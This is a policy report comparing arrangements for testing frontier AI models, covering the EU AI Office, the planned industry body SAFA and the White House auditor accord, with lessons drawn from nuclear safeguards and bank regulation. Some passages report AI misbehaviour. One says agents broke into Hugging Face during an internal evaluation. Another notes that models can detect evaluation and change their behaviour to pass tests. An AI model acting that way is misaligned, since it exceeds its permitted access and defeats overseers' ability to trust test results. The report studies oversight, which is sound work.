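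The EU has tested at least one restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos, but AFP reported that this took months after the American export control orders. In spring 2026, Virkkunen had told Parliament that access would become mandatory in August "where necessary", but an unnamed EU official told AFP that the same problem could arise again. The official is probably right, because EU law cannot override an American order, and neither could Australia's planned law.

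### How unusual the EU's powers are

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* puts the Office's powers in context by surveying the EU and other jurisdictions without a frontier AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

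The EU's AI Office handles both testing and enforcement. This meets the first condition for a distinct mandate, at least on paper, because a national authority in Europe can't order the developer of a general-purpose model to open it for testing or to withdraw it from the whole EU.

The mapping counts what is written in laws and policies, so it can't show how well any of these bodies test. UK AISI, for example, has no power to compel anyone, but it has published far more about dangerous models than the AI Office.

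### Is legal power enough?

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that its rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already made companies hand over information, though he gave no details. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Office can draw on the panel's 60 experts, according to Arab48.

Four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules don't apply while a company is researching, developing or testing a model. Regnier replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The dispute matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. But even on Regnier's reading, the Commission seems to need an incident before it can act at that stage, although testing is meant to prevent incidents.

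Other critics worry more about resources. Brando Benifei, one of the four and a lead negotiator of the Act, says the Office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supports giving the Office more power but warns in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that "one bottleneck should not replace another". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit partnering with FAR.AI on the tender, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems the best use of a small team, because the Office would learn more from repeating one important test for each of those companies than from collecting paperwork from thirty.

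Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the Office does this. Uuk objected that the draft rules did not require publication of evaluation results. The final rules don't appear to require it either, judging by the list of contents in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Office could safely publish how many models it has tested itself and how often its results differed from the developer's.

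More staff wouldn't make the Office politically independent, because it is part of the Commission, which also has to manage the EU's relations with Washington. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Even if the Office's testers reached an independent conclusion about an American model, the Commission could decide not to act on it. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the Office's "operational independence", which the power to fine companies doesn't provide.

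## Can a body founded by AI companies be separate from their own testing?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would set safety standards for the most capable models. Each company already tests its own models and decides when to release them. The three would also found SAFA and probably pay for most of it, so it could easily end up repeating their judgements. It is more likely to be separate if it does something a company can't do for itself, such as approving the auditors who check all the companies. When news of the plan came out in September 2026, the founders hadn't decided whether SAFA would test any models.

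### From FINRA to SAFA

SAFA grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chair. In July, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan for an American standards body funded mostly by the AI industry. The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier", and developers would voluntarily submit those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, models would have to pass it before deployment in the US.

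Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers' fees largely fund FINRA, but a firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join by law, and FINRA can inspect, fine or expel it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis also wanted independent members to hold a majority on the new body's board.

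The companies first sought a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the order's failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition may well have caused. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

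OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They still cite FINRA as their model, but nobody has described what enforcement powers the planned body, SAFA, would have. Without compulsory membership or oversight by an agency like the SEC, SAFA could not stop a company that disliked its rules from leaving.

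SAFA was apparently still at the planning stage in early December. One news aggregator reported an October launch, but The Information's sources had hoped for the end of 2026 or early 2027. No charter, chief executive or launch announcement has come to light since. In September the working group was still discussing names and hadn't approached everyone on its list.

Some of those names show how hard it would be to find qualified outsiders. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Barnes founded the evaluator METR, which might need SAFA's approval as an auditor. Christiano advises the US institute and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which gives him a role at one of SAFA's founders. Both probably know far more about testing models than anyone the founders could find without such ties.

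### Three possible jobs for SAFA

李 lists four functions under discussion. SAFA would:

- support third-party testing before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

Reports differ on who would get help with testing. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes direct help for developers testing their own models. That would make SAFA partly a service for its members, and it would have trouble judging work it had helped with.

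SAFA would overlap least with its members' testing if it only set standards and accredited auditors. No company can make its rivals follow its rules or credibly approve their auditors. Common rules could also help evaluators, who have little bargaining power now. For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

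An evaluator that insists on 20 days to test a model may lose the work to one that accepts less time. If SAFA required 20 days for every member's models, no member could gain by offering less. But OpenAI, which gave SecureBio four days, would help write the rule. SAFA would also need its own testers to repeat part of the auditors' work, or it would have to accept their results without checking them.

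Some members of the working group would go further and have SAFA run tests in addition to those of the US institute, which they think lacks the resources to examine increasingly complex models. The institute's small budget makes this plausible. But because the institute works with developers under confidentiality terms, SAFA might unknowingly repeat its tests, and only the developer would see both sets of results.

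Company-funded tests could also give the government an excuse to keep its own institute small. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role government testing would play if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

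Direct testing by SAFA would overlap most with what its members do, because they already test for cyber, biological and deception risks. The main exception would be "held-out" tests, which developers haven't seen and so can't train their models to pass. A company can hide a test from the staff who train its models, but outsiders have to trust that it has. A separate body could keep one test secret from every developer and run it on all their models in the same way.

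Hassabis expected this to take time, with the body first developing its tests in consultation with the companies and later learning to write its own. Until then, its tests could miss the same problems as the companies' tests. A body that borrowed OpenAI's methods, for example, would probably have missed what UK AISI found in Astra.

### What the companies have done together before

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. They described it in the Forum's *Our purpose* as "one vehicle" for companies to discuss and act on AI safety, and said that safety standards and evaluations needed more work. The Forum's members also helped start a fund of more than $10 million for outside research, including work on standardised third-party evaluations, according to Longterm Wiki.

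The Forum doesn't approve or reject its members' models. SAFA's planners want a body with more power to enforce standards and perhaps a direct role in testing. But the two organisations would share three founders and much of their subject, so it's fair to ask why the companies don't strengthen the Forum instead. 李 reports that one person who had worked on Forum matters was sceptical of the plan and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation.

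In the summer of 2025, two of SAFA's founders, OpenAI and Anthropic, also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, while its own reasoning models refused less often but got more answers wrong.

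The exercise is decent evidence that competitors can test each other honestly, since Anthropic published a result favorable to OpenAI. But each company had a reason to be polite, because the other was writing a report about it. The results came too late to affect any release, and OpenAI cautioned that they weren't exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

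Two companies did all this without a shared body, but the number of evaluations would grow quickly if more companies joined. If every company tested every other company's latest model, three companies would need six evaluations and six companies would need thirty. A central tester would need only one per company. It could also use the same test each time, which would make the results easier to compare.

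### An auditor by 31 December

Six companies have meanwhile promised to let outsiders check their safety work. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* (2026) lists the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team oversee those controls, have an outside party assess its safety practices, and have an independent board committee receive reports from both that team and the outside party.

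The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the companies now have until 31 December to hire external auditors. By the same date they must form the internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

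The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It is also unclear what the work is. The September text covers a company's safety practices, while the December statement has the auditor monitoring "model safety". An auditor could review safety practices by reading documents and interviewing staff, but would need access to the models to monitor their safety.

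Unless SAFA launches within weeks, each company will choose an auditor before a common system for accrediting auditors exists. If SAFA starts accrediting auditors in 2027, it will come under pressure to approve the firms its founders already use.

Anthropic's choice of evaluator shows why accreditation would matter. In September it announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a business deal with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Nonprofits have conflicts too, though some disclose them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it admits having a reason to stay on good terms with them, because they give it free computing and access to unreleased models.

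The accord also overlaps with SAFA because its signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". These meetings would include Meta, which SAFA's planners don't expect to cover in their first round of assessments. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products.

Government backing for the meetings might also protect the companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Hassabis suggested that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. No company could do this alone, so it would give SAFA a job clearly distinct from its members' testing. But coordinating a slowdown is legally risky. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their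 products, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that safety talks of this kind would need a narrow government waiver. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord might serve as one, but no court has confirmed this.

### Should the companies set the bar?

The companies' best argument is that they can act sooner than Congress. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Robinson was criticising self-regulation and called the accord "no substitute for hard law", but that pace also makes waiting for a law look dangerous. The argument would be more convincing if SAFA were moving faster, as Hassabis wanted a working body before the end of 2026.

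AI companies can also offer money and expertise. Large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and people who could earn high salaries at an AI company, and industry could pay for both. Common methods would make the results more useful. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues that a shared technical language would let national and international institutions trust each other's work. That passage is about Appia, another project to write criteria for assessing AI, and the Network has published its own guide for evaluators. Because several other groups are already writing common methods, SAFA would need to get companies to use them.

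Agreed rules might also make government action more predictable. When the US restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to negotiate without an established procedure. Under Hassabis's plan, the model would have gone through a published review before release, and Anthropic would have worked with the standards body on any serious flaws found later. But TechCentral points out that the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the procedure.

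Critics mainly object to the founding companies writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The founding companies could set standards that their own models already meet, then add paperwork that a smaller competitor can't afford. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most startups but not a company that is just reaching it.

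Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary rules would work. According to TechCentral, he has argued that international standards bodies in finance worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. SAFA could answer some of this criticism by adopting a rule that a founder currently breaks, such as a requirement to give evaluators 20 working days, which OpenAI's timetable for Astra would not have met.

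### Who could stop a release?

Anthropic is helping to plan SAFA, but Amodei wants a government agency to have the final say. In a June essay, he proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen the other risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The agency could then block a dangerous model or order its withdrawal.

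Anthropic can consistently support both plans if it sees SAFA as a stopgap. Amodei's agency wouldn't need to run the tests itself, so the main difference is that the companies couldn't overrule it. OpenAI's June proposal was weaker on this point. Its evaluator couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

A government agency can overrule companies, but its independence also needs protection from politicians who want to please them. Officials recently asked staff at the US institute to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the industry.

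Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would test the models. The table compares them with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who tests or checks | Who could stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members test their own models | The developer |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise | The other company, after release | The developer |
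| White House accord | The developer, plus an auditor it hires | The developer |
| SAFA, as reported in September | Undecided | The developer, unless SAFA gets enforcement powers |
| Hassabis's proposal, once review is mandatory | The standards body, working with federal agencies | The standards body, for the US market |
| Amodei's agency | Qualified third parties | The agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government |
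| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

In every case, the developer could stop its own release and the US government could still use export controls. SAFA, as reported, would not change who decides whether to release a model. It might still influence that decision if customers or insurers refused models that hadn't met its standards, but nobody has announced such a policy.

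The SAFE AI Act would separate testing from the companies most clearly, because government staff would test models even before a company used them internally. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills and the only one with support from both parties. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would give SAFA more scope for a role, because someone would have to decide which organisations were fit to verify models. If the new regulator made that decision, SAFA could supply technical standards without deciding who inspects its founders. If the regulator accepted SAFA's list of verifiers, those founders would be helping to choose their own inspectors.

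## What happened when nuclear inspectors had to work with national and regional systems?

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check parties that also check themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the UN system, verifies that states don't divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons. Each state keeps its own accounts of this material. In Western Europe, a regional inspectorate was already inspecting nuclear plants when the IAEA arrived. The IAEA uses the states' accounts and the regional inspectorate's work, but it also takes its own measurements and has refused to stop.

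The regional inspectorate belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom also ran a shared laboratory, which lost much of its original purpose in little more than a decade.

### How the IAEA checks a state's accounts

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept "safeguards", meaning checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. Under the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, these checks are meant to detect in a timely way any diversion of a "significant quantity" of material. For plutonium that is about 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one warhead.

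The state divides its plants into "material balance areas" and records what enters and leaves each one. The basic calculation resembles stocktaking in a shop:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 left. If a count finds 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The gap may be a measurement error, so the IAEA has to state how accurate its figure is. Inspectors measure a sample of the material themselves, and they use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits.

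The calculation is less reassuring at plants that process material as a liquid or powder, because those forms are harder to measure. In a 1967 trial, ten IAEA inspectors monitored a plant in New York State that reprocessed used reactor fuel. Less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for. But at a plant that handled five tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be 15 kilograms, or nearly two significant quantities.

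Paragraph 31 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Paragraph 7 requires it to verify that system's findings, including through "independent measurements and observations". The IAEA must also take account of how technically effective the state's system is. A state with good accounts may therefore face fewer inspections, but it can't replace the IAEA's measurements with its own.

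Governments argued over this wording in 1970. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan wanted the IAEA to verify only how a state carried out its controls, not what those controls found. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on independent measurements, and Japan and the Euratom states gave way. Under Japan's version, the IAEA would only have audited states' procedures. Inspectors could have confirmed that a state had an excellent procedure for weighing plutonium without weighing any themselves.

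The IAEA needed people and equipment to make use of its right to measure. Its governing board decided that all inspectors must be full-time IAEA staff, so governments can't lend their own officials, though they can refuse individual inspectors. In 1975, the IAEA finished building its own laboratory for analysing samples. It never expected that laboratory to handle every sample, so it planned a network with national laboratories, whose results it would regularly compare. This let it delegate much of the analysis while keeping enough capacity to notice if a national laboratory's results looked wrong.

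### Euratom's offer of spot checks

Euratom had its own inspectors before the NPT existed. Western Europe needed American nuclear fuel and technology in the 1950s, and Fischer (2007) writes in *Nuclear Safeguards* that European states gave Euratom a safeguards system that met American demands. American officials disagreed in 1958 about whether the IAEA should carry out the inspections instead, but Euratom kept the role. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, fought the decision because he thought it amounted to self-inspection and would lead other regions to demand the same arrangement.

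The NPT reopened the dispute. Euratom's member governments instructed their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the treaty's safeguards, while the IAEA only made "spot checks" on whether Euratom was doing so effectively. Fischer, who was a senior IAEA official at the time, says the proposal had no basis in the treaty. But the Europeans had a strong bargaining position because Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons, including West Germany, refused to ratify the NPT until they knew what inspections they would have to accept.

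The IAEA and Euratom signed a compromise in April 1973. Each body would apply its own safeguards, and Euratom's inspectors would spend more days at every plant than the IAEA's. A protocol would coordinate their work and limit duplication. Japan later got similar terms, on condition that it built a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's.

The IAEA's negotiators publicly justified the special terms on technical and organisational grounds. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction" and says the real reason was to get the Euratom states and Japan to ratify the treaty. Ozga (2001) describes a wider pattern of states giving up controls they considered desirable to protect their sovereignty when negotiating over regional nuclear bodies. The IAEA did better in 1973, when it made concessions on how much it would inspect but kept its right to measure.

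It could not use that right until the agreement took effect in 1977, and the two sides were still settling arrangements for some important plants in 1979.

### Two inspectors for one job

The compromise put two sets of inspectors in the same plants. At some, IAEA staff watched Euratom staff work, an arrangement the two bodies called the "observation regime". At others, they worked as a joint team. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both then in the IAEA's safeguards department, described the resulting duplication in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995). In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in the Euratom countries. Euratom probably took at least as many, although about half the combined number would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

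On 28 April 1992 the heads of the two organisations signed the New Partnership Approach. They dropped both earlier arrangements and adopted the principle of "one job, one person", with quality checks on the work. They also agreed to share laboratories, use the same instruments, plan inspections together and replace inspectors with equipment where they could.

The IAEA's inspection effort then fell steeply. The table shows it in person-days a year.

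| Where | Before the partnership | Under the partnership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A German plant making uranium fuel | 450 | 65 |
| A plant making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel | About 650 | 330, with the plant not fully operating |
| A second mixed-fuel plant | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with further cuts expected |
| All the Euratom states under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

Part of the 60% fall in the total came from the shutdown of two large plants rather than from the partnership, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo don't separate the two effects. The three plants in the table account for about 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved, and one of them was running below capacity. The clearest evidence that the old arrangements wasted time comes from the German plant, where the IAEA cut its effort by 86%, mainly by limiting inspections to what its own criteria required and sending only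 one inspector on routine visits.

The IAEA moved some of the effort it saved to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. Repeating Euratom's work in Germany had left it with fewer inspectors for countries that had no experienced inspectorate of their own.

### Could the IAEA still reach its own conclusions?

"One job, one person" sounds a lot like delegation, because if a Euratom inspector visits a reactor alone, the IAEA has to learn what happened there from someone else. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, addressed this worry in June 1992, when he told the governing board that members would accept a real partnership, but not one "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA had to have access to all necessary information and draw its own conclusions.

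The IAEA and Euratom tried to meet this condition in their plan for ordinary power reactors. Each reactor would get one full stocktake and three shorter visits a year, plus extra inspections when used fuel left the site. One inspector from either body could make the shorter visits. A Euratom inspector working alone could install or remove the sealed camera units, which carried devices to confirm where they had been. Staff from both bodies would then review the recordings together in Luxembourg, so the IAEA would see them for itself even though it relied on Euratom to handle the cameras.

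This was a sensible settlement, but some of the equipment it depended on wasn't ready. In 1995 engineers were still developing a way to reveal tampering with one of the surveillance systems. The negotiations were also slow. Hansard (1993) records that, 18 months after the signing, the British government was still looking forward to their completion.

The evidence for the savings is also better than the evidence for the IAEA's independence. Thorstensen and Chitumbo say that the IAEA performed every activity its criteria required and drew independent conclusions. They give no figures for how often it disagreed with Euratom or caught Euratom's mistakes, which would have shown whether its second opinion was useful.

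In 1991 Argentina and Brazil tried a different arrangement by founding a joint agency, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. It was roughly the kind of regional body that Cole had feared. The two countries had been nuclear rivals, so each had a reason to inspect the other carefully, though that reason could weaken if both governments ever wanted to hide the same thing. They also signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that lets the IAEA verify ABACC's findings, much as it does Euratom's.

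### Accurate accounts that left things out

Independent measurements can show that a state's accounts are correct, but not that they are complete. During routine inspections, IAEA inspectors looked mainly at material the state had declared, at points in each plant that the two sides had agreed on beforehand. Iraq exploited this at its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Safeguards covered two research reactors there, their fuel stores and a small fuel plant, but the site had more than 80 other buildings that inspectors couldn't enter on routine visits. Some of those buildings had housed central parts of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered in 1991.

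North Korea found it harder to fool inspectors, partly because the IAEA had learned from Iraq. The IAEA found that the plutonium North Korea presented as product didn't match the plutonium in its waste, which suggested that it had separated more than it declared. Satellite images also convinced the IAEA's governing board that North Korea probably had undeclared waste stores. The images came from national intelligence, so the IAEA depended on a member to know where to look. When it asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused. The board reported the breach to the UN Security Council, which Fischer says was reluctant to act, and at the end of 1995 the IAEA still couldn't verify that North Korea's declaration was complete.

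In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a protocol that gives inspectors more information and access, including to any building on a nuclear site. During the negotiations, some EU countries had objected that the plans were too intrusive and might expose commercial secrets. AI developers could make the same argument, and it deserves an answer, but Tuwaitha in Iraq is a strong reason not to let the inspected party choose which buildings inspectors can enter.

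The IAEA continues to rely on national systems despite these failures. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency still trains the national and regional authorities whose work it checks. Better national accounts make its inspections easier, as long as it doesn't assume those accounts are complete.

### The laboratory without a customer

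Euratom's Joint Research Centre had its own staff, buildings and reactors, but its members didn't need much of what it produced. This failure was almost the opposite of that of an inspectorate that accepts too much.

The centre was supposed to help six countries catch up in nuclear technology, but Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (European Commission, 1995) describes a weak start. Euratom's first five-year research budget, which also paid for outside contracts, was 215 million units of account, each worth one US dollar. That was less than a quarter of what the six governments were spending on the same fields themselves. Euratom also had to compete with its own members for scarce specialists.

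To save time and money, Euratom gave up on building a new centre and took over national sites in Italy, West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. France kept its laboratory in Grenoble after talks about transferring it failed. The largest site was Ispra, in northern Italy, where more than half of the centre's 1,466 scientific and technical staff worked in 1961.

Euratom reassured its members that it would fill gaps in their programmes and not compete with them. It therefore concentrated Ispra's work on Orgel, a type of reactor that no member was developing. This avoided duplication, but no member had a strong reason to want the result. When Ispra's staff presented Orgel to nuclear companies in 1965, the companies had made their basic investment decisions years earlier. France also blocked cooperation with the US on the design, because it didn't want to hand technology to American competitors.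 In 1967 the Commission invited industry to design a prototype, and the only response came from the consortium that had built Orgel's experimental reactor. Ministers cancelled the project in 1969.

By then the members had also stopped agreeing on what Euratom was for. They argued about which reactors to support, and each wanted contracts and jobs roughly equal to what it had paid in. After a budget dispute in 1965, Euratom had to get its spending approved every month and couldn't start new projects. The Commission admitted in 1968 that governments had kept their money for their own industries and given orders to national companies.

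National rivalry was only one cause of the Orgel reactor project's failure. Oil was cheap in the mid-1960s, which made nuclear power harder to sell, and American reactors were already on the market. Orgel might have failed even if members had stayed loyal to it. But they had also given the centre no other job important enough to keep it going after Orgel failed.

Governments found it harder to close the centre than to neglect it. In December 1971 France rejected a three-year plan to reform it. The French representative then realised that his country would pay more with no programme than with almost any programme, because salaries and maintenance would still have to be paid. Two weeks later ministers renewed the previous year's programme with small changes. By then the centre had dropped "nuclear" from its official title. Under a compromise in 1973, it stopped developing industrial reactors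 and turned to nuclear safety, non-nuclear research and public services such as measurement.

The centre's loss of its original purpose did not show in its staff numbers. It had 1,582 scientific and technical staff in 1974, more than in 1961. It eventually found useful work, and the Joint Research Centre still considers nuclear research an important part of what it does.

Some of Euratom's research had done well throughout. Guzzetti singles out nuclear fusion, where Euratom coordinated all the main laboratories from the beginning. The centre's measurement bureau in Belgium also kept working through the crisis and became a model for the 1973 reform. Fusion was too expensive for any one member, and precise common measurements are useful to everyone, whereas Orgel's only advantage was that nobody else was doing it. Euratom's inspectors were more like the fusion and measurement programmes, because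 their reports could reassure outsiders in a way that a government's own reports couldn't.

A shared AI body could pass the test of a distinct mandate at the start of this report by building something no member has, and still be irrelevant if no member would use it. Common scoring methods look more like the measurement bureau's work than like Orgel, provided that institutes adopt them.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

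Many people have proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but others think the comparison is misleading. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. The critics point out that AI has uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies develop much of it. Experts also disagree more about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

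The division of labour between the IAEA and its members seems likely to work well for AI evaluation too. A shared AI body could make full use of a national institute's test records, as paragraph 31 would suggest, and still repeat some of the tests, as paragraph 7 would require. It could let one member run a test if others could examine the complete transcripts, much as the IAEA and Euratom reviewed the same recordings. The IAEA's comparisons between laboratories also resemble the Network's pilot, in which three teams tested one model and found a mistake in Singapore's scoring.

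Measurement is a much bigger problem. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and two competent laboratories should get nearly the same answer. The Network's teams got three defensible scores from one model on one reading test because they prompted it differently. AI also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium, since there is no agreed level of hacking skill or deception above which a model becomes dangerous. AI evaluators usually have to argue about what a score means, whereas an inspector can tell a state how much plutonium is missing and how accurate that figure is.

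Accounting for models would also miss the most obvious kind of theft, which is copying. Stealing plutonium leaves the closing stock too low, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights could do part of a seal's job by showing whether the file a company tested is the one it released. But it couldn't reveal a copy, and a company can change how a product behaves without changing the weights, by giving it new tools or removing a filter.

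Unlike plutonium, recent AI models can also detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Rost argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this. More access was the IAEA's main remedy after Iraq, but it would help AI inspectors less than it helped nuclear inspectors.

Access may be harder to get, too. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. An AI test can also expose sensitive information on both sides, since the evaluator may learn how the model works and the developer may learn how to pass the test.

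The nuclear comparison works best for the computer chips used to train models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that large training runs need huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide. Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips have only one to three companies, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could count chips, check them for tampering and compare them with companies' reports of how they are used. One proposal is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

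Computing power can be measured, but it is only a stand-in for danger. By 2024, regulators had begun to give extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they intended to raise that threshold over time. This approach assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing power. Better training methods could let a developer build a dangerous model below the threshold, whereas nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. Inspectors could use a perfect count of chips to decide which models to test, but they would still have to test them.

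## What happened when bank and aircraft regulators delegated checks?

The IAEA insisted on taking its own measurements, but some other regulators have delegated much more. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks with teams that consist mostly of other authorities' staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers make many of its safety findings. Both regulators kept the final decision, but the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding software that contributed to two crashes. Auditors have criticised the ECB's dependence on national authorities' staff since 2016, but they haven't linked it to a comparable failure.

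### Joint teams for the largest banks

Until 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks. Many of those banks needed rescuing after the 2008 financial crisis. The rescues increased government debt, and the weakened governments then put their banks at risk. In 2012, EU leaders decided to centralise supervision. The Single Supervisory Mechanism, which combines the European Central Bank and the national authorities, began work in November 2014.

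The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) describes how the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities divide the work of supervising banks. At the time, the ECB directly supervised 129 "significant" banking groups with more than €21 trillion in assets. A bank could qualify as significant because of its size, its importance to the economy or its cross-border business, among other reasons. National authorities supervised about 3,200 smaller banks under the ECB's oversight, and the ECB could take over the supervision of any of them if it thought this necessary.

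Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team. An ECB coordinator leads the team, but its national members work from their own authorities' offices. The team drafts decisions about the bank, and a supervisory board that includes national representatives reviews them. The decisions are then adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects.

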